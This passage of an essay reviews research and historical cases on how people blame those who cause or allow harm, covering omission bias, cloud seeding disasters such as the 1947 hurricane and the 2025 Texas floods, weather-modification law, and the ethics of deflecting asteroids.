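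Knobe's finding explains why "I don't mind" can sound callous about a hurricane but harmless about a cloudy day. It doesn't show how people would judge the owner of a fan, because the chairman knew whether his programme would help or harm the environment. To test the fan case, Knobe would have needed a third chairman, whose programme was as likely to help the environment as to harm it.

### Harm by action and by inaction

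People also tend to judge harm more severely when somebody causes it by acting than when somebody lets it happen, which psychologists call omission bias. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, tested 313 Americans in a repeat of a classic 1991 experiment. In one story, a tennis player, John, knows that his opponent, Ivan, is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In some versions John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while Ivan orders it. Ivan gets a stomach ache in every version.

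Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare them and adjust their answers. Those who read that John had spoken up still judged him more harshly, by a little under half a standard deviation. They also thought he had done more to cause the stomach ache and had intended it more, which may partly explain the harsher judgment. The participants expected more regret over staying silent than over speaking, the opposite of what the psychologists had predicted from earlier research on regret.

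*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combined 21 samples and found an average difference of about the same size, though with a wide margin of error and some signs that journals had published positive results more readily. The difference was larger when people judged or blamed someone than when they chose what to do. *The omission strategy* proposes that people may prefer to do harm by inaction because they know others will condemn them less for it.

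If so, someone who refuses to move a deadly storm from one town to another may be partly worried about how people in the second town would react to them. Their refusal would then be weak evidence about which outcome they think is better.

People also judge an act less harshly if the harm is a by-product rather than a means. Ziano, Wang and colleagues found this in samples of 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans (*Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*). People would presumably think worse of an AI that set out to flatten a city with a hurricane than of one that did the same damage by redirecting the hurricane to get an apple off a table.

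These experiments support the psychological half of the paralysis argument, because many people treat causing harm as worse than allowing it. But John knew what the dressing would do, and none of the experiments involved harm that the person causing it could not have foreseen, such as the harm a driver causes by altering next month's storms.

### Dimming the Sun

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by releasing tiny particles high in the atmosphere. It would change weather patterns over whole continents, and most people have barely heard of it.

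*Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,076 Americans. About 33% supported further research and 44% opposed it. When asked for the first thing that came to mind, a quarter of respondents rejected the idea outright, some because they thought nobody should meddle with nature or with God's Earth. Another 22% were sceptical, often because they feared unintended consequences.

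Earlier surveys had found far more support for research, as high as 81% in one case. Buck and colleagues warn against concluding that opinion has turned, because the introduction they gave respondents listed several risks and may have influenced people who knew little about the subject. *Not Yet Partisan* (Policy & Politics, 2026) surveyed 3,210 Americans in 2022 and found moderate support for laboratory research, less for field trials and very little for immediate use. Pew Research Center's *U.S. adults have mixed views on whether geoengineering would help reduce effects* reported that most people worried about unintended consequences from both solar geoengineering and cloud seeding.

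About 21% of the people Buck and colleagues surveyed thought it partly or completely true that the US government was already putting chemicals in the air to counteract global warming, and half were unsure. No such programme exists. A fifth of Americans may therefore already think that someone caused a hot summer or a flood.

People would have more grounds for suspicion if solar geoengineering were actually used. SRM360's *Will scientists know if SRM caused extreme weather* points out that extreme weather would inevitably follow any use of the technology, because extreme weather happens anyway. Scientists could look for changes in how often such events occur, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a particular flood would have happened without geoengineering.

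### The hurricane that turned towards Georgia

In October 1947 a hurricane crossed Florida and moved into the Atlantic. On 13 October an aircraft from Project Cirrus, a cloud-seeding study by General Electric scientists and the US military, dropped about 80 kg of crushed dry ice into the storm, some 560 km off the coast. The hurricane then turned west and struck near Savannah, Georgia, two days later, killing one person.

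Irving Langmuir, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist who led the research, believed that the seeding had turned the storm. Many people in Georgia agreed and blamed the project. Some threatened to sue, but no court held anyone responsible. Meteorologists found that the hurricane had begun to turn before the aircraft reached it, and that an unseeded hurricane in 1906 had followed a similar path.

The evidence is therefore strongly against Langmuir's claim, though nobody could rerun the storm without the dry ice. He was oddly keen to claim responsibility, given that he was the scientist with the most to lose from a lawsuit. If the seeding had worked, he would have shown that people could steer hurricanes.

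According to FCEA's *Could climate engineering technologies weaken hurricanes?*, research on weakening hurricanes was mostly very tentative after the public reaction to Cirrus. The US government did not begin its main programme, Project Stormfury, until 1962. Its scientists hoped to weaken hurricanes by seeding the clouds around the eye, but they could seed a storm only if it had less than a 10% chance of coming near inhabited land within a day. Huang and colleagues note that the scientists carried out few experiments and that the results were inconclusive.

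The rule did not protect Stormfury's officials from blame. In 1965 they planned to seed Hurricane Betsy but called off the flights when it turned towards land. Newspapers had not heard about the change of plan and reported that the seeding had begun. Betsy then hit the Bahamas and Florida, and the officials spent about two months convincing Congress that they had not seeded it.

China and Japan objected when Stormfury's scientists considered moving their experiments to the Pacific. China did not want a seeded typhoon to change course and hit its coast. Japan preferred to put up with typhoons because they bring much of its rain.

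### Salt over the Black Hills

On 9 June 1972, researchers from the South Dakota School of Mines and Technology made two flights near the Black Hills and seeded clouds with powdered salt. That night, up to 15 inches of rain fell in about six hours. A dam failed above Rapid City and the flood killed 238 people.

Many survivors suspected that the seeding flights had contributed to the flood. A panel of experts concluded that the seeding had not contributed significantly, because moist winds were already rising against the hills and the winds higher up were too weak to carry the storms away. But the researchers had chosen to seed on an afternoon when thunderstorms were building, so it was easy to call them careless regardless of the salt's effect.

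A group of survivors sued the federal government, which had paid for the research. In 1977 a federal appeals court held that they could not sue on behalf of victims who had not first filed their own claims with the government. The court decided the case on procedural grounds, so it did not have to rule on whether the seeding had made the flood worse.

### Two small clouds in Texas

In the early hours of 4 July 2025, a storm dropped most of its 12 inches of rain on the hills of central Texas. East Idaho News' *No, weather modification did not cause the deadly flash floods in Texas* reported that the Guadalupe River rose almost a foot above its highest level in 93 years. The floods killed at least 134 people.

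Two days earlier, the company Rainmaker had seeded two small clouds near the town of Runge, about 150 miles from the worst of the flooding, CBS News reported. According to TBPN Digest's *Rainmaker CEO Augustus Doricko* (2025), the aircraft released 70 grams of silver iodide, a salt that helps ice form. Insurance Journal's *Misinformation on Cloud Seeding Swirls After Deadly Texas Floods* (2025) adds that the flight lasted 20 minutes and that Rainmaker suspended operations the same day because the air was unusually moist. Both clouds were gone by late afternoon.

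Czopek (2025), in *Naturally occurring rainfall caused deadly Texas flooding, not a corporation's cloud seeding*, explains that meteorologists blamed the flooding on the remnants of Tropical Storm Barry, which brought intense rain to a flood-prone region. Scientists quoted in Science Feedback's *Texas floods not caused by cloud seeding dam release but likely worsened* said the seeding had effectively no influence.

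Rainmaker (2026) later announced that radar had confirmed 143 million gallons of water from its operations in Oregon and Utah, which would cover less than 2 square kilometres to a depth of 12 inches. The company believes it produced much more than it could confirm, but it would have needed many times that amount to cause the Texas flood.

The scientists were judging whether the seeding could have added enough rain to matter, and the evidence that it could not is overwhelming. In the broader sense of influence used here, "effectively zero" is harder to defend. The flight disturbed the air a little, so without it the heaviest rain might have fallen in a slightly different place. But the same is true of every lorry driving through Texas that afternoon, and nobody could have known whether any of them was making things better or worse.

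After the deadly floods in Texas, some people blamed cloud seeding, but nobody blamed lorries. EBU Spotlight's *Questions raised over role of cloud seeding in deadly Texas floods* reports that Michael Flynn, a retired general with more than two million followers on X, raised questions about Rainmaker's cloud-seeding flight, although a seeding project had operated in the area since 1997. SAN's *A flash flood devastated Texas. Conspiracy theories quickly followed* reports that others accused the US military or Bill Gates. Some spread antisemitic theories that also blamed Rainmaker and its investors for the flooding after Hurricane Helene in 2024.

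Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, proposed a federal ban on all weather modification. Congress held a hearing later that year. Clark (2026) reports in *Engineer Says 'It's Critically Important' The US Invests Heavily In Weather Modification* that the state regulator also investigated and found that the seeding had not contributed to the flood.

Many Americans thought officials were at fault. In a YouGov poll that month, 52% said better preparation by the government could have prevented most of the deaths, according to Mahoning Matters' *Were Texas flood deaths avoidable?* The question mentioned the government, which may have increased that figure. Still, officials could have issued warnings and moved people off the riverbank, whereas Rainmaker could do nothing about the rain.

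### What the law forbids

From 1967 to 1972 the US Air Force seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to prolong the monsoon and turn enemy supply routes to mud. When this became public, it led to the 1977 Environmental Modification Convention. Its members promise not to use such techniques in war, or for any other hostile purpose, to injure another member through effects that are "widespread, long-lasting or severe", and meeting any one of these three conditions is enough. The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season.

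The treaty covers deliberate manipulation of natural processes on Earth or in outer space, so it would forbid steering a hurricane or an asteroid into an enemy. It expressly permits peaceful uses. If a country pushed a hurricane away from its own coast and the storm hit a neighbour, it would not break the treaty, because the damage would be a side effect. The neighbour would have to rely on the general rule that countries should not cause serious harm across borders.

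Tennessee banned weather modification in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Anyone who breaks Florida's law can face five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The laws in Tennessee and Florida apply to people who release substances into the air for the "express purpose" of affecting the weather, the temperature or the sunlight. They cover someone who releases 70 grams of silver iodide to change the weather, but not a power station that warms the climate by burning coal, because the station's purpose is to make electricity. The people in Knobe's experiments would probably still say that the station's owner was warming the climate intentionally.

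A person who suffers damage can also sue, but it is hard to prove that weather modification was the cause. In the late 1950s, ranchers in west Texas persuaded the courts to stop a company from seeding clouds over their land. Farmers had hired the company to prevent hail, and the ranchers testified that they had seen rain clouds break up after its aircraft flew through them. In 1950, a New York judge had refused a similar request from the owner of a holiday resort, who feared that the city's attempts to make rain for its reservoirs would keep his guests away. The judge thought the city's need for water outweighed a speculative loss of business.

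Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Weather is chaotic, so under that test almost any flight would count as a cause of almost any storm a month later. It makes more sense to ask how much the flight raised the chance of harm.

That leads to a different difficulty. Suppose solar geoengineering raised the yearly chance of a severe drought in some region from 5% to 6%. Over a century, the region could expect six droughts instead of five, so the technology would account for about one in six:

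(6% − 5%) / 6% ≈ 17%.

If farmers had to show that geoengineering probably caused their drought, a 17% chance that it did would be far too low. Every farmer would lose their claim, even though geoengineering had done harm. A fund that paid each farmer a sixth of their losses would bring compensation much closer to the harm geoengineering caused.

### Moving an asteroid's point of impact

Anyone who deflected an asteroid would have far more trouble denying responsibility. When astronomers first discover that an asteroid may hit the Earth, they can usually narrow the possible points of impact only to a line across the globe. In early 2025 an asteroid called 2024 YR4 briefly had a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and its line ran from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. Later observations ruled out an impact.

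A spacecraft could push an asteroid off course, as DART showed, but a push that is too weak would only move the point of impact, perhaps into another country. The push could also break the asteroid. In a 2019 planning exercise, experts deflected most of an imaginary asteroid headed for Denver, but a fragment about 60 metres across broke off and destroyed the centre of New York.

Suppose an asteroid is certain to kill a million people in country A unless someone deflects it. A mission has a 90% chance of making it miss the Earth and a 10% chance of moving the impact to country B, where it would also kill a million. The mission lowers the expected number of deaths from 1,000,000 to 100,000. But the people of B, who were safe, now face a 10% risk of disaster, and they could reasonably object that they did not consent to it.

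The objection would be weaker if governments decided earlier. Suppose astronomers know that the asteroid will hit one of ten countries along the line, with equal probability. The same mission then reduces each country's risk from 10% to 1%, so all ten have reason to agree to it. But most asteroids that look dangerous at first turn out to miss, so governments that acted early would pay for many unnecessary missions.

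If the mission failed, B could prove what had happened, because astronomers could calculate where the asteroid would have landed without the push. Nobody could make a similar calculation for the hurricane of 1947. Whether B could claim compensation is less clear. A 1972 treaty requires a country that launches an object into space to pay for damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. But an asteroid is not launched, and lawyers have not settled whether the treaty covers one that a spacecraft has pushed.

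### What blame follows

In the weather cases, people were blamed for events that nobody controlled. The crew that seeded the hurricane in 1947 could not have steered it to Georgia, and Rainmaker could not have flooded the Guadalupe. Stormfury's scientists were blamed for a hurricane they had not seeded.

Belief that someone controls the weather explains more of the anger. People who think that the government or a billionaire can make storms have a reason to be angry after a flood. They are wrong about the facts, but right that anyone who had caused the flood would deserve their anger. But this belief does not explain the anger of Klima's respondents, most of whom doubted that anyone could change a hurricane.

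In both the survey and the recorded cases, people tended to blame someone who had deliberately interfered with the weather, or seemed to have, when the weather then turned out worse than they expected. Involvement alone doesn't explain their anger, since everyone who disturbs the air is involved in later storms.

The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Klima could change one detail of a story at a time and measure the effect, but the respondents received a gift certificate for imagining a disaster, whereas the people of Rapid City had lived through one. However, we remember the flights over the Black Hills only because a flood followed them. Pilots have seeded clouds on thousands of other days, and hardly anyone has asked what happened next. The recorded cases therefore show what people do when seeding and disaster coincide, but not how often seeding leads to blame.

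Blame and praise are poor measures of what people value. Knobe's participants gave the helpful chairman almost no praise, but they surely cared whether the environment improved. Likewise, the flood in Texas would have been just as terrible if Rainmaker had never existed.

The happiness ratings in Klima's survey are better evidence about values. Respondents rated their happiness at 3.71 when a weakened storm hit their own area as forecast, but 1.80 when it hit someone else. They cared where the storm went, apparently because they cared what happened to the people in its path, although some may simply have disliked the idea of scientists diverting a storm onto others.

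In most of the stories, though, the respondents' own homes were at stake, so they were not neutral observers. A better test of Armstrong's reply to Slepnev, which none of these surveys ran, would ask people who live far away to compare two storms that do equal damage to two similar towns, with no scientists involved.
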